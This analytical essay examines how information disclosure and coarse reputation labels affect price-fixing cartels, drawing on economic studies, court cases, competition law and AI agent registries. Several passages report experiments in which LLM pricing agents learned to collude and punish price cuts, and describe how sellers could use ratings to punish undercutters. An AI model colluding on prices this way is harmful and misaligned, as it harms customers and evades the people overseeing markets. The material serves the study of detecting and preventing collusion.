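Chile provides stronger evidence, because its petrol stations came under a disclosure rule at different times. From March 2012, stations around Santiago had to post their prices on a government website and update them within 15 minutes of changing them at the pump. The rule was extended to the rest of the country in stages by July. Luco (2018), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, used this timing to compare margins in six cities between 2010 and 2013, and found that disclosure raised margins by 9% on average.

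The effect depended on whether drivers used the information too. Luco measured this using the locations of people who searched for prices on a smartphone app. Margins rose most where few people searched, and rose least or fell where many did. The largest increases were in low-income areas.

### Cases that went the other way

Buyers as well as rivals can see public prices, and sometimes the buyers respond more strongly. *Price Uncertainty and Market Power in Retail Gasoline* describes an Italian motorway where drivers could not compare prices until signs began showing those at the next four stations. Luco cites a study by Rossi and Chintagunta in which such signs reduced margins by 20%. When Israeli supermarkets had to publish their prices online, price differences between stores shrank quickly and price levels fell some months later.

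Sellers may also need time to learn how to use the information. Byrne and de Roos found that petrol stations in Perth, Australia, took twelve years to learn to coordinate through a system that required them to report the next day's prices to the authorities.

Another Australian case seems to contradict Stigler more directly, because only sellers could see the data. The country's five major petrol retailers shared station prices every 15 or 30 minutes through a private service called Informed Sources. The competition authority sued them in 2014, and one retailer left the service under the settlement. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that margins then rose by about 50%, with increases of 5.9 cents per litre at the retailer that left and 3.4 cents at its rivals.

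After the settlement, however, the service collected the departing retailer's prices by hand, so the other four could still see them. The departing retailer could no longer respond quickly to its rivals, and it began changing its prices less often. Byrne and colleagues argue that this amounted to a commitment to keep prices steady, which made it safer for the others to raise theirs. The departing retailer's profits rose by 4%, compared with 38% to 77% for its rivals. The case shows the danger of cutting off one firm's access to the data, but not what would have happened if all five had lost it.

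A second Chilean policy suggests that uncertainty can help sellers coordinate. Lemus and Luco (2020), in *Price Leadership and Uncertainty about Future Costs*, studied a rule that made petrol stations more certain of their future costs by limiting weekly changes in wholesale prices. Retail margins then fell, and the drop was largest in markets where coordination had seemed strongest.

### How information helps a cheat

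Information about rivals can also help a firm choose when and how to cheat. Suppose a northern and a southern firm agree to stay out of each other's home markets. Each market has ten customers, who will pay up to 10 each in a good month and up to 6 in a bad one. Good and bad months are equally likely. Each firm knows which kind of month its home market is having and charges the most its customers will pay. Production costs nothing, but transport to the other market costs 2 per customer.

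If the northern firm doesn't know whether the south is having a good month, it has two ways to cheat. It can charge just under 6 and be sure of winning all ten southern customers, for a gain of about 40. Or it can charge just under 10, which earns about 80 in a good month and nothing in a bad one, for an average of 40. If it does know, it can wait for a good month and gain 80.

Suppose the southern firm always notices an intrusion and its response wipes out the intruder's later profits. Each firm earns an average of 80 a month at home. If southern demand is secret, the northern firm will keep to the agreement as long as it values next month's profit at more than a third of this month's. If it can see southern demand, that threshold rises to one half. Two firms that value next month's profit at 40% of this month's can therefore collude only if neither can see demand in the other's market.

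The example simplifies a model from *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018). In the model, firms can learn about demand in a rival's market from the rival's past prices and sales, because market conditions may persist from one period to the next. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that more precise information of this kind never makes it easier to divide up markets and can make it harder. The result assumes that firms always notice intrusions, can observe one another's costs, and can set the best price at home without information from elsewhere.

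If an intrusion can go unnoticed, more information can either help or hurt collusion. When firms have no information about each other, one can try selling in the other's market, and the home firm will find out only if it loses customers. When they have perfect information, a firm can wait for the best moment to cheat. Sugaya and Wolitzky give an example in which collusion is easiest with information of intermediate precision.

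Earlier theorists often missed this problem because they assumed that firms act only on information they all share. Under that assumption, better information can't hurt a cartel, because members can always agree to ignore some of it. But they can't stop a firm from acting on what it has learned privately.

### Cartels that shared only totals

Several illegal cartels took steps to hide members' figures from one another. At Italian meetings of a cartel in isostatic graphite, an industrial material, representatives passed around a calculator and each secretly added their company's sales. Everyone saw the total and could work out their own market share, but not anyone else's.

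A European cartel in copper plumbing tubes, which operated from 1988 to 2001, shared less detail as it became better organised. At first, members reported their deliveries in each country to someone who compiled them in a spreadsheet. From 1998 they reported to a statistical bureau, which returned only totals. Plasterboard makers used an independent consultant in the same way, and makers of low-density polyethylene used a consulting firm.

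Members who see only total sales can still detect overselling. If a firm's agreed share is 30% and it finds that it has only 25%, it knows that others have sold too much, but in a cartel of five it can't tell which ones. In a cartel of two, each member can work out the other's sales by subtracting its own from the total.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's theory fits the copper cartel well. Its members protected one another's home markets, and each national market had a leader who set prices. Intrusions were easy to spot until at least 1995, because tubes had to carry a separate certification label for each country. Members therefore had less need for detailed sales figures to catch an intruder.

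Companies might also have hidden their figures because they didn't want competitors to see them. Sugaya and Wolitzky find this plausible, but note that their explanation holds even if a cartel can inspect its members' books. According to research by the economist Joseph Harrington, intermediaries audited members of the vitamins, plasterboard and citric acid cartels. Those intermediaries knew much more than they told the members.

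The wider evidence is thin. In Harrington's survey, three of the four cartels that relied heavily on totals also divided up home markets, compared with 10 of the 20 others, but the difference is not statistically significant. The question still matters for investigators because, as Wolitzky explained in MIT News' *Study offers new view of how cartels work*, firms accused of price-fixing sometimes point to how little information they shared.

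### The secret bid in Kumatori

Court records from the Japanese town of Kumatori show that a cartel hid information to prevent cheating. Local builders took turns winning the town's construction contracts. Before each auction they chose a winner, and the others agreed to bid higher.

In 2006 the town invited five of them to bid on a public housing project about 17 times the size of their usual contracts. The contract was large enough to tempt a designated loser to undercut the winner. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2024) describes how the organisers responded. Right after the town's briefing, they collected the project plans from the four designated losers and kept them for two weeks so that those firms couldn't estimate the cost. On the day of the auction, an organiser showed each loser a slip of paper with a bid above 700 million yen, but nobody told them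 what the winner would bid.

The winner bid 630 million yen, and the others bid between 705 million and 723 million. The gap between the two lowest bids was 11.4% of the town's reserve price, whereas in the ring's other auctions it averaged less than 1%. A designated loser that had tried to win by bidding 650 million would still have lost and would have exposed itself as a cheat.

Kawai and colleagues modelled a ring that chooses the winning bid at random on large projects and keeps it secret. They estimated from the ring's bidding data that this would raise its expected profits by about 56%, from 525 million to 820 million yen. The estimate depends on assumptions about costs and how much the builders valued future contracts. Only the housing project shows the pattern the model predicts for very large contracts.

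In the model, secrecy helps the ring only before the auction. Afterwards, the ring needs the town to publish every bid so that it can catch anyone who tried to cheat and failed. If the town published only the winning bid and the winner's name, a failed attempt would go unnoticed and the ring would gain nothing from randomising.

### An algorithm that hides the booms

An intermediary can also vary what it reveals as market conditions change. In *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026), an algorithm observes demand, discloses all, some or none of that information to competing firms, and recommends a price. The firms can undercut the recommended price, but they see one another's prices afterwards. Because undercutting is most tempting when demand is strong, the firms benefit most when the algorithm reveals demand if it is weak and otherwise hides how strong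 it is.

Suppose two firms sell an identical product that costs nothing to make. At a price of p they can sell s − p units in total, where s is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 20. A monopolist that knew s would charge s/2. If the firms value next period's profit at about 58% of this period's, the best policy has a cutoff at 16:

| Demand, s | What the algorithm tells the firms | Price it recommends |
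|---|---|---|
| Below 16 | The exact value of s | s/2, which is between 5 and 8 |
| 16 or above | Only that s is at least 16 | 9 |

When the firms know only that s is at least 16, they expect it to be 18 and total profit to be 81. A firm that undercuts gains 40.5 now and loses future profits worth the same amount, so it has no reason to cheat. If the firm knew that s was 20, it would gain 49.5 by undercutting the price of 9, and the agreement would fail.

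Firms that could see demand would have to cut prices in booms to reduce the temptation to undercut one another. At s = 20, the highest price they could sustain is about 5.3. The algorithm keeps the price at 9 just by withholding information about demand. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that, if a monopolist would charge more when demand is higher, this policy raises the average price compared with full disclosure and doesn't lower the price at any level of demand.

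The results depend on the market. When firms sell somewhat different products, the best policy may hide only intermediate levels of demand. Sugaya and Wolitzky also cite Harrington and Ortner (2025), who assume that demand changes affect firms separately and cancel out across the market. In that case, the algorithm's best policy is to reveal everything.

Sugaya and Wolitzky compare their model with RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to competing landlords and which the US Department of Justice sued in 2024. RealPage combined private data from its clients with information from more than 50,000 phone calls a month, but it didn't show landlords individual competitors' detailed figures. One study found that landlords who used the software charged much less than others during the financial crisis and slightly more in other years, which fits the model's prediction of flexible prices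 in downturns.

There is no direct evidence that RealPage withheld data to stop landlords from undercutting its recommendations. The reason given to one client was the risk of an antitrust problem. The model also assumes that every competitor uses the software, but many landlords don't.

### What pricing programs needed to see

Experiments with pricing software show that programs can learn to collude without instructions or an intermediary. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), simple programs set prices against each other and learned by trial and error. Each could see the prices both had charged in the previous round. Two programs typically closed 70% to 90% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned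 to high prices.

In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (2021), the same researchers adapted Green and Porter's model so that the programs could no longer see exactly what their rivals had done. Given enough time, the programs still learned to collude. They started temporary price wars when the market price was low, whether the cause was cheating or weak demand, so they sometimes punished rivals that hadn't cheated, as Green and Porter had predicted.

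Language models can collude without this long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) asked pairs of GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own past sales and profits. The agents charged more than competing firms would, and small changes in the prompt's wording affected how much more. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the exact prices are a poor guide to what current models would do.

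*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) found that letting seller agents message each other made collusion more likely, though the tendency to collude also differed between models. Agents might use messages to replace information that a marketplace withholds, but they would have to believe one another. Albaek and colleagues doubted that the Danish concrete makers could have shared prices through their own trade association, because a firm that gives secret discounts has a reason to lie about them.

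## Could a cartel run on good-or-bad labels?

In theory, a cartel could run on good-or-bad labels. A label carries too little information for sellers to negotiate a price or divide up customers, but if they already know the price, it can be enough for them to punish a seller who undercuts it. Whether labels help a cartel depends mostly on who assigns them and what a seller must do to get a good one.

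### What a label leaves out

Coarse labels seem like a safeguard against collusion because a cartel needs a lot of information. In a full history, past prices and sales show what customers will pay, customers' names show whose territory a seller entered, and dates show who cut prices first.

A label leaves all of this out. If Ann's firm has a bad label, its rivals can't tell whether it gave one customer 2% off or sold at half price for a year, so they can't fit the punishment to the offence. They also can't use the label to divide a market, because assigning each of 100 customers to one of two firms takes 100 bits, and a good-or-bad label holds only one.

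An experiment with language models offers some support. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents running on DeepSeek-R1, an open model from early 2025, set prices repeatedly. Two patient agents with equal access to each other's past prices charged about 22% more than competing firms would. When one agent had less access than the other, prices were only about 7% above the competitive level. This shows that collusion can weaken when a seller loses price data. But the agent with less data got no label in its place, so the result doesn't show whether a label could replace the data. It also doesn't show what would happen if both agents had equally little data.

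Sellers also may not need the record to agree on terms. They can settle on a list price, a round number or whatever price their shared software recommends, and then need the record only to identify whom to punish. Agents that write labels about one another can also use those labels to send messages. If they have agreed on a code, ten successive good-or-bad labels can encode any of 1,024 prices.

### A market with two prices

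Clark and colleagues mention sellers choosing between two prices as an example of a prisoner's dilemma, but they do not work out which prices would let those sellers collude, so the thresholds below come from applying their theorems to this market.

Suppose a large population of sellers meets in random pairs. Each pair competes for one customer, and both sellers choose at the same time between a high price, H, and a low price, L. The cheaper seller gets the sale, sellers with equal prices split it, and production costs nothing. If L is more than half of H, undercutting pays. With H = 10, the sellers earn:

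| | L = 6 | L = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 10 | 5 each | 5 each |
| Both charge L | 3 each | 4 each |
| One undercuts the other | 6 for the undercutter, 0 for the other | 8 for the undercutter, 0 for the other |

For the sellers, charging H is cooperation and charging L is defection. After rescaling, so that each gets 1 when both charge H and 0 when both charge L, the gain from undercutting and the loss from being undercut are

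g = (2L − H)/(H − L) and l = L/(H − L) = g + 1.

At L = 6, g is 0.5 and l is 1.5. At L = 8, g is 3 and l is 4.

Consider first a record of each seller's own past prices. As l is always greater than g here, such a record can sustain the high price if g is below 1 or if l is greater than g + g². Substituting g + 1 for l turns the second condition into g² < 1, so both come to the same thing:

L < 2H/3.

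With H = 10, the sellers can therefore keep the price at 10 if the low price is 6, but not if it is 8.

The gain from undercutting once must be less than what a seller loses in one encounter when both charge L instead of H. At L = 6, undercutting gains 1 and a low-price encounter costs 2. At L = 8, undercutting gains 3 and a low-price encounter costs only 1, so a bad mark on a seller's record must cost it more than three high-price encounters to deter cheating. But an honest seller who meets a known cheat also charges 8 and gets the same mark. Each mistaken mark would then put marks on more than three other records, each of those would do the same, and the cartel would break down.

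A simpler record supports less collusion. If the sellers only count each other's price cuts and treat anyone below a limit as good, the condition Clark and colleagues give for such strategies, g < l/(1 + l), becomes L < 0.618H. L = 6 meets this condition, but at most 60% of sellers can be in good standing. Both sellers in a pair then charge 10 in at most 36% of encounters, and customers pay about 7.44 on average. If sellers had a dated list of past prices, customers would pay close to 10.

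A record that also includes partners' prices can sustain the high price at both values of L. Two sellers with good labels charge 10, and any other pair charges L. A seller keeps its good label if both charged the same price and loses it if the prices differed. At L = 6, a bad label needs to last only one encounter, because a seller that cheats gains 1 and then loses 2. At L = 8, the label must last at least four encounters, because the seller gains 3 and then loses 1 in each encounter with a bad label. Whoever keeps the record must count those encounters, but the next seller sees only "good" or "bad".

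So the label doesn't need to show a price, a customer or a date. The sellers know the agreed price from the norm, and they use the label only to decide whether to charge it.

### Gifts and quantities

Own-action records cannot sustain mutual giving because g equals l, so no penalty can be larger than one and smaller than the other. In price competition with a low price of L = 6, however, charging the low price earns a seller 1 extra against a rival who charges 10 and 3 extra against a rival who charges 6. A penalty between 1 and 3 therefore deters sellers from undercutting a rival who charges 10 but still lets them punish one who charges 6.

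Competition over quantities works the other way. Suppose two sellers each produce three or four units, and the market price is 12 minus their total output. Each earns 18 if both produce three and 16 if both produce four. If only one produces four, it earns 20 and the other 15. That makes g = 1 and l = 0.5, so a firm gains more by overproducing against a restrained rival than against one that is also overproducing. Firms could not sustain restraint here even with a complete log of each firm's own output.

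| Game | g | l | Record of own actions | Record of both players' actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual giving, b = 5 and c = 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Fails | Works |
| Prices of 10 or 6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Works | Works |
| Prices of 10 or 8 | 3 | 4 | Fails | Works |
| Quantities of three or four | 1 | 0.5 | Fails | Works |

Recording less information won't necessarily hurt cartels before it hurts honest communities. If the record contained only each agent's own actions, cooperation in mutual giving would end, but the sellers in the 10-or-6 market could still collude.

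### How far the example reaches

The cartel's failure at L = 8 depends on sellers having only two prices. If they can also charge 4, a record of each seller's own prices is enough to sustain the cartel. Nobody would cheat by charging 4, because undercutting a rival who charges 10 would earn 4, less than the 5 from sharing the sale. But 4 works as a punishment, because two sellers who both charge it earn only 2 each. The cartel can charge 4 against any seller who has ever charged 8, and count only prices of 8 as offences. This meets Clark and colleagues' conditions for a punishment that players are not tempted to misuse. Real sellers usually have many prices to choose from, so the two-price result overstates how well limiting records to own prices prevents collusion.

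In these comparisons, "fails" means only that, when records contain some errors, everyone always defects in the only equilibrium that is both strict and coordination-proof. With perfect records, the sellers could sometimes sustain a price of 10 even at L = 8, by never again charging 10 when competing with anyone who had undercut. The successes also require that sellers stay in the market for a long time, that errors be rare, and that customers be willing to pay 10 and unable to look elsewhere.

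Random pairing is the least realistic assumption. Most cartels consist of a few firms that meet repeatedly and can retaliate from their own experience, so removing the labels would not stop them. Keppo and colleagues found that three patient selling agents raised prices by 36%, four by 11% and five by only 3%. Labels would matter most to a cartel in a large market, where a seller rarely meets the same rival twice.

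### What earns a good label

A label of the same size can help or harm a cartel depending on what it measures. Suppose a seller in the example undercuts a rival by charging 8 instead of 10:

| A seller is good if it has ... | Label after undercutting | Effect on the cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Spared its rivals by charging the agreed price | Bad | Other sellers know whom to punish |
| Served customers as promised | Good | Other sellers cannot identify the undercutter |
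| Completed its contracts | Depends on which contracts count | Helps if the contracts include price agreements among sellers |

A label for how well a seller serves customers can be as coarse as one for whether it spares rivals, even if it is based on a detailed inspection of deliveries and complaints. As long as prices do not affect the label, the cartel cannot use it to enforce its price. Clark and colleagues note that players who know only the outcomes of their own encounters cannot sustain cooperation in a very large population. The sellers in the example would have only that information about each other's pricing, and the price would fall to 8.

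A promise not to undercut is also an agreement, so a marketplace that lets agents register any agreement and marks down those who break one could enforce a price-fixing deal without anyone having intended that. To prevent this, the assessor would have to read the contracts or accept only agreements between a buyer and a seller.

### Who assigns it

In the example, a seller who cuts its price to 8 takes a sale worth 5 from its rival and saves the customer 2. The rival wants others to know about the price cut, while the customer has no reason to complain and may leave a better rating. Ratings therefore help a cartel much more if sellers rate one another than if only buyers do.

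A cartel would also fail if its members could secretly delete their own price cuts from their records. Price competition in the example always involves complementarity, because l is greater than g. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* rules out cooperation in such games, whether in a cartel or an honest community, when players can erase evidence about themselves. The proof covers equilibria that survive small random changes in payoffs.

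Two American cases show what a central body can do when it keeps the labels. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled on a boycott by the Fashion Originators' Guild of America, whose members wanted to stop shops from selling cheaper copies of their dresses. According to the opinion (FindLaw, 1941), the Guild listed cooperating retailers on white cards and the rest on red cards, and sent both sets to manufacturers. Members were to sell only to retailers on the white cards. About 12,000 retailers signed up, more than half of them only because they feared losing their supplies. The threat was serious because the Guild's 176 members sold more than 60% of women's garments with a wholesale price of $10.75 or more.

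Manufacturers needed only one bit of information about each retailer, but the Guild needed much more to assign that bit. It sent shoppers to inspect stores, ran trial and appeal tribunals to decide which dresses were copies, and audited its members' books. It fined members who sold to retailers on the red cards. The Court upheld an order against the scheme, although the regulator had not found that the Guild fixed prices or limited production.

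In an earlier case, associations of retail lumber dealers circulated a list of wholesalers who had sold directly to consumers, according to the Supreme Court's 1914 opinion (on FindLaw). Members who reported a wholesaler were asked for the number of the railway car, the customer, the shipper, the date, and the places of origin and delivery, but the list gave only names and addresses. The dealers had not agreed to boycott anyone on it, and faced no fine or other penalty for buying from a listed wholesaler. The Court still inferred a conspiracy, because the list's natural effect was to turn retailers away from wholesalers who had never wronged them, as happens in indirect reciprocity.

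In both cases the label marked trading partners, not members who broke a price agreement, so neither is direct evidence of price-fixing enforced by labels. They do show that hundreds of firms can organise a restraint of trade using only a list of names, if somebody collects the details behind it.

Reputation labels can also work against a cartel. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes that platforms give AI agents trust scores based on how well they have followed the rules. An agent caught colluding could lose access to communication channels, shared memory or tools, or be temporarily banned, with harsher penalties for repeat offences. In this system, "good" means nearly the opposite of what it meant to the Guild. The hard part is distinguishing collusion from prices that are high for other reasons.

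### Good to members, bad for everyone else

In a cartel, a seller keeps a good reputation after overcharging a customer but loses it after taking a rival's customer. Biologists have studied similar double standards in groups that help their own members and refuse to help outsiders.

Masuda (2012), in *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation*, modelled a population in which people know the labels of their own group's members but judge outsiders by a single label for their whole group. Observers could use different rules for encounters within and between groups, for example condemning a refusal to help a good member but approving of a refusal to help a good outsider. Masuda searched all 4,096 combinations of second-order rules and found that some made full cooperation stable and others made in-group favouritism stable. When observers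 had to apply the same rule to both types of encounter, only full cooperation remained stable.

But people can also favour their own group without a double standard if labels do not travel. Nakamura and Masuda (2012), in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, gave each group its own observer, who assigned labels to everyone and shared them only within the group. All observers used the same rule. Suppose half of all encounters are within groups and observers make mistakes 1% of the time:

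| Assessment rule | Help for members of one's own group | Help for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 50% | 50% |
| Simple standing | 99% | About 97% |
| Stern judging | 99% | 50% |

Under stern judging, groups disagree about outsiders for the same reason that private observers disagree about one another. People almost always cooperate within their own group but help outsiders only about half the time. With b = 5 and c = 1, this pattern can resist both defectors and unconditional helpers. Under simple standing, people help outsiders far more often, but at those payoffs unconditional helpers can invade unless more than 80% of encounters are within groups.

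*Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024) cites work by Kessinger and colleagues in which cooperation could collapse when reputations stayed within groups. But *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026) finds that group labels can stabilise additional cooperative strategies when they reflect how a group's members behave.

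Refusing to help outsiders is different from making them worse off, as a cartel does. A closer parallel is a group whose members earn good reputations by drawing effort away from a larger community. In *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation* (Schnell and Muthukrishna, 2024), players could contribute to a local pool shared only by their own group or a global pool shared by everyone. They then decided whether to help another member of their local group, based on that member's reputation.

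One setting has five groups of five players. A contribution costs 1 and produces 3 in the global pool or 2 in a local one. If everyone contributes globally, each player receives 3. If one whole group switches to its local pool, its members each receive 2 from it and still get 2.4 from the other groups' global contributions, for a total of 4.4. Everyone else's share falls to 2.4. The other groups then have a reason to switch too, and once they all do, each player receives only 2. Global cooperation wins only if a global contribution produces more than five times as much as a local one. The general pattern was the same under each of the leading eight norms, so better rules for judging refusals did not solve the problem.

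Gross, Méder and colleagues (2024) object in *Indirect reciprocity can foster large-scale cooperation* that the model lets players exchange help only within their local group. In reply, Schnell and Muthukrishna agree that wider cooperation would be more stable if people often dealt with outsiders, but argue that a local group is by definition the people one deals with most. The assumption that help stays within the group fits a cartel fairly well, because customers do not take part when sellers reward and punish one another. Customers' losses would affect a seller's standing only if customers assigned the labels.

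People do not seem to confine their judgements to their own group as sharply as these models allow. In Tateishi and Imada's experiment, participants rated donors who had helped a recipient. The recipient's reputation affected these ratings more when donor and recipient both belonged to the participant's group, but participants readily used that information for outsiders too.

### The missing experiment

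As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared how much the same AI agents collude when given labels and when given full logs. Zhu and colleagues compared one-bit signals with written gossip, but in games where cooperation hurt nobody. Keppo and colleagues measured collusion and varied access to price histories, but did not test labels.

Such an experiment would need to test for punishment as well as measure prices. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that high prices amount to collusion only if sellers punish those who undercut. They test for this by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price for a single period, and comparing its rival's next price with the rival's price in the original. A firm that cares only about current profit would lower its own price by 29% to 44% of the cut, so only a larger reduction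 suggests punishment.

Sellers that earn similar profits can respond very differently to a rival's price cut. Tran and Yu trained copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, against two kinds of rival. Copies trained against a rival that matched their prices kept their own prices high but ignored a price cut completely. Some of the copies trained against a rival that cheated learned to punish a cut by matching it in full. Both types earned nearly the full cartel profit when paired with themselves. Of nine language models that set prices from a prompt alone, only one punished price cuts.

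Keppo and colleagues defend measuring prices alone, because high prices harm customers whatever causes them. That justifies using prices to measure harm, but prices alone would be misleading when comparing logs with labels. If agents kept prices high out of habit, prices would stay high after labels replaced the logs, and the labels would wrongly appear to sustain a cartel.

The two-price market would be a useful test, run once with a low price of 6 and once with a low price of 8. Agents could see a label based on each seller's own prices, a label based on both sellers' prices, a label for honest service, or a full log. If they behave as the theorems predict, the own-price label should support punishment and a price of 10 only when the low price is 6. The two-price label should support both in either market, and the service label should support them in neither. Adding a price of 4 should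 then allow the own-price label to support them when the low price is 8.

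## Which details can be kept from agents and shown to auditors?

A label that hides prices and customers from would-be colluders also hides them from investigators. If a seller's label turns bad, an investigator who sees only labels can't tell whether the seller cheated a customer or undercut a rival. Tran and Yu test for collusion by looking for punishment of price cuts, which they can't do without prices. A mistaken label is also hard to correct, because an agent can't contest it without knowing which action led to it.

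Giving only an auditor the full history may avoid this problem. The auditor keeps everyone's label up to date, and other agents see only the labels. Some cartels used intermediaries in much the same way, so this arrangement protects customers only if the auditor doesn't work for the sellers and sellers don't earn good labels by charging high prices.

### One transaction, step by step

Suppose Ann and Dora sell translations, and Bob and Carl buy them. Dora and most other sellers have secretly agreed to charge 10. Each seller has a label that shows whether they serve customers as promised, and prices do not affect the label.

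| What happens | What Ann and Bob see | What Carl and Dora see | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob looks up Ann, whose label is good | Ann's label | Ann's label | Ann's label and the history behind it |
| Bob orders 100 pages at a price of 8 | The whole order | Nothing | The order, signed by both |
| Ann delivers 60 pages and Bob complains | The delivery and the complaint | Nothing | The delivery and the complaint |
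| The auditor rules that Ann broke her promise | The ruling and the evidence | Nothing | The ruling, the evidence and the rule behind it |
| Ann's label changes | "Bad" | "Bad" | Both labels and the reason for the change |

Carl sees the bad label and buys elsewhere. Dora sees the label too, but it doesn't show her that Ann charged 8, so she can't use it to punish undercutting. The auditor knows the price and can check whether other sellers retaliate against anyone who charges less than 10.

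Suppose Ann appeals and shows that Bob had cancelled 40 of the pages. The auditor can check Ann and Bob's signed messages and restore her label. Carl and Dora see that her label is "good" again, but not the reason.

### How competition law treats shared information

Competition authorities already decide how much rivals may learn about one another. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission gives most weight to what the information reveals. Exchanging current prices, pricing plans, production capacity or demand forecasts can be illegal even without proof that it affected the market. The Commission treats an exchange as part of a cartel if it helps members check whether others are keeping to the agreed terms.

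Firms with a legitimate reason to pool data should use aggregated and historical figures as far as possible, exchange them less often and restrict access. The Commission's guidelines contain no safe harbour, according to a summary on JD Supra, so each exchange needs its own assessment. In one of the Commission's examples, three firms with 80% of a market compare their costs. A third party could turn the figures into an anonymous ranking, but the Commission warns that even aggregated data could help so few firms collude.

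Producers of essential medical products also use an arrangement that closely resembles split access to try to prevent shortages. A consultant collects their figures under confidentiality agreements and returns only aggregated results. The law firm Mills & Reeve says that, as a general principle, each participant in a data pool should see only its own information and the final aggregated information of the others.

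Aggregating data can protect customers less than this approach suggests. In *Information exchange in cartels*, Awaya and Krishna (2020) modelled firms that can't see one another's prices and whose own sales vary greatly by chance. Total sales vary less, so a secret price cut is likely to raise the total noticeably. Under some conditions, publishing accurate totals let firms earn nearly monopoly profits, even though nobody could tell who had cut prices. Without the totals, profits were low.

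Federal policy statements once gave American firms a "safety zone" for surveys run by a third party. The statements were written for health care but widely used elsewhere. The data had to be more than three months old and come from at least five firms, with none contributing more than a quarter of any figure. The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, calling them too permissive about information sharing, and the Federal Trade Commission followed in July. The withdrawal did not make all such surveys illegal, but firms could no longer count on being safe if they met the conditions.

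The RealPage settlement sets stricter limits for one company's rent-pricing software. Under the US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), the software can no longer use competing landlords' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent, with a narrow exception for properties that have too little data of their own. RealPage may train its models on competitors' nonpublic data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. The software also can't show landlords one another's nonpublic data, "regardless of form, aggregation, anonymization, or age".

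RealPage did not admit wrongdoing. A North Carolina judge has approved the final judgment, WSOC-TV reported. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) dates the news to May 18.

Neither the guidelines nor the judgment discusses reputation labels for AI agents, but their tests can be applied to a label for honest service:

| Test | EU guidelines | RealPage judgment | Label for honest service |
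|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Historical data preferred | At least 12 months old, and only for training models | Fails if it reflects recent conduct |
| Aggregation | Totals across firms preferred | Landlords can't see even totals of nonpublic data | Fails, because it combines only one agent's transactions |
| Identity | Individual firms should be hard to recognise | Removing names is not enough | Fails, because it names the agent |
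| Public availability | Customers and outsiders should have equal access | The general public can readily find it | Passes if customers can read it too |
| Subject | Prices, capacity and business plans are sensitive | Rents, occupancy and pricing strategy are sensitive | Passes if prices don't affect it |

The label fails three of the five tests, but these tests matter mainly for commercially sensitive information. Knowing whether a seller delivers what it promised helps customers but reveals little to rivals about its prices. The Commission recognizes that sharing current information about named sellers can be beneficial, as when online marketplaces protect buyers by telling one another who sells counterfeits.

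A label showing that a firm charged the agreed price would be illegal however coarse it was, because its purpose is to monitor a cartel. Making the label public would not make it legal, because the Commission also objects to public announcements that have no clear benefit to customers and show competitors how to act or what will happen if they don't.

A label old enough to pass the age test could be too old to be useful. In the donation game, suppose b = 5, c = 1 and an agent values each round at 90% of the one before. If a good label brings help 15 rounds later, that help is worth about 1.03 points today, slightly more than the 1 point the agent gives up by helping. If the help comes 16 rounds later, it is worth about 0.93 points, so the agent does better to refuse.

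### What agent registries publish

Existing and proposed registries for AI agents differ greatly in who can see the details behind a reputation:

| Design | What other agents can see | Who can see the details |
|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 | Individual ratings, raters' addresses and any linked files | Everyone |
| ERC-8126 | A risk score, if the verifier publishes it | The holder of the agent's wallet |
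| Hu and colleagues' framework | Rulings and codes that reveal tampering | Authorised regulators |

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are shared ledgers that anyone can read. The first draft (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) stored only permissions to give feedback on the ledger itself and kept the ratings in separate files. A later version put each rater's address and a score from 0 to 100 on the ledger. A rating could also link to a file describing the task and giving proof of payment. Raters can revoke their feedback and anyone can respond to it, but nobody can delete the links.

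The registry went live in January 2026 with a looser format. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied it on three blockchains until mid-May, when it held more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 pieces of feedback. Ratings could be almost any number and measure anything from reliability to revenue. The registry has no official score, and readers choose which reviewers and categories to include in an average.

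At least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, but a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Posting a rating typically cost $0.0027 on Base, the cheapest of the three blockchains. An agent's owner can't rate it directly but can do so from a new account. Competing sellers could use the same method to punish someone who undercut them.

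Xiong and colleagues traced which reviewers had received their first funds from a common source. A shared source suggests coordination but doesn't prove it. Removing those reviewers' feedback left 86.8% of rated agents on Base with no ratings.

One recommendation is to require each rating to refer to a verifiable payment or task. This would make fake reviews harder to post, but if the payment record is on a public ledger, rivals can see what the customer paid. The registry already contains commercial data, including 730 entries on Base that report agents' revenues. If auditors could see payment records but agents could not, an auditor could verify the payment and publish only that the reviewer was a real customer.

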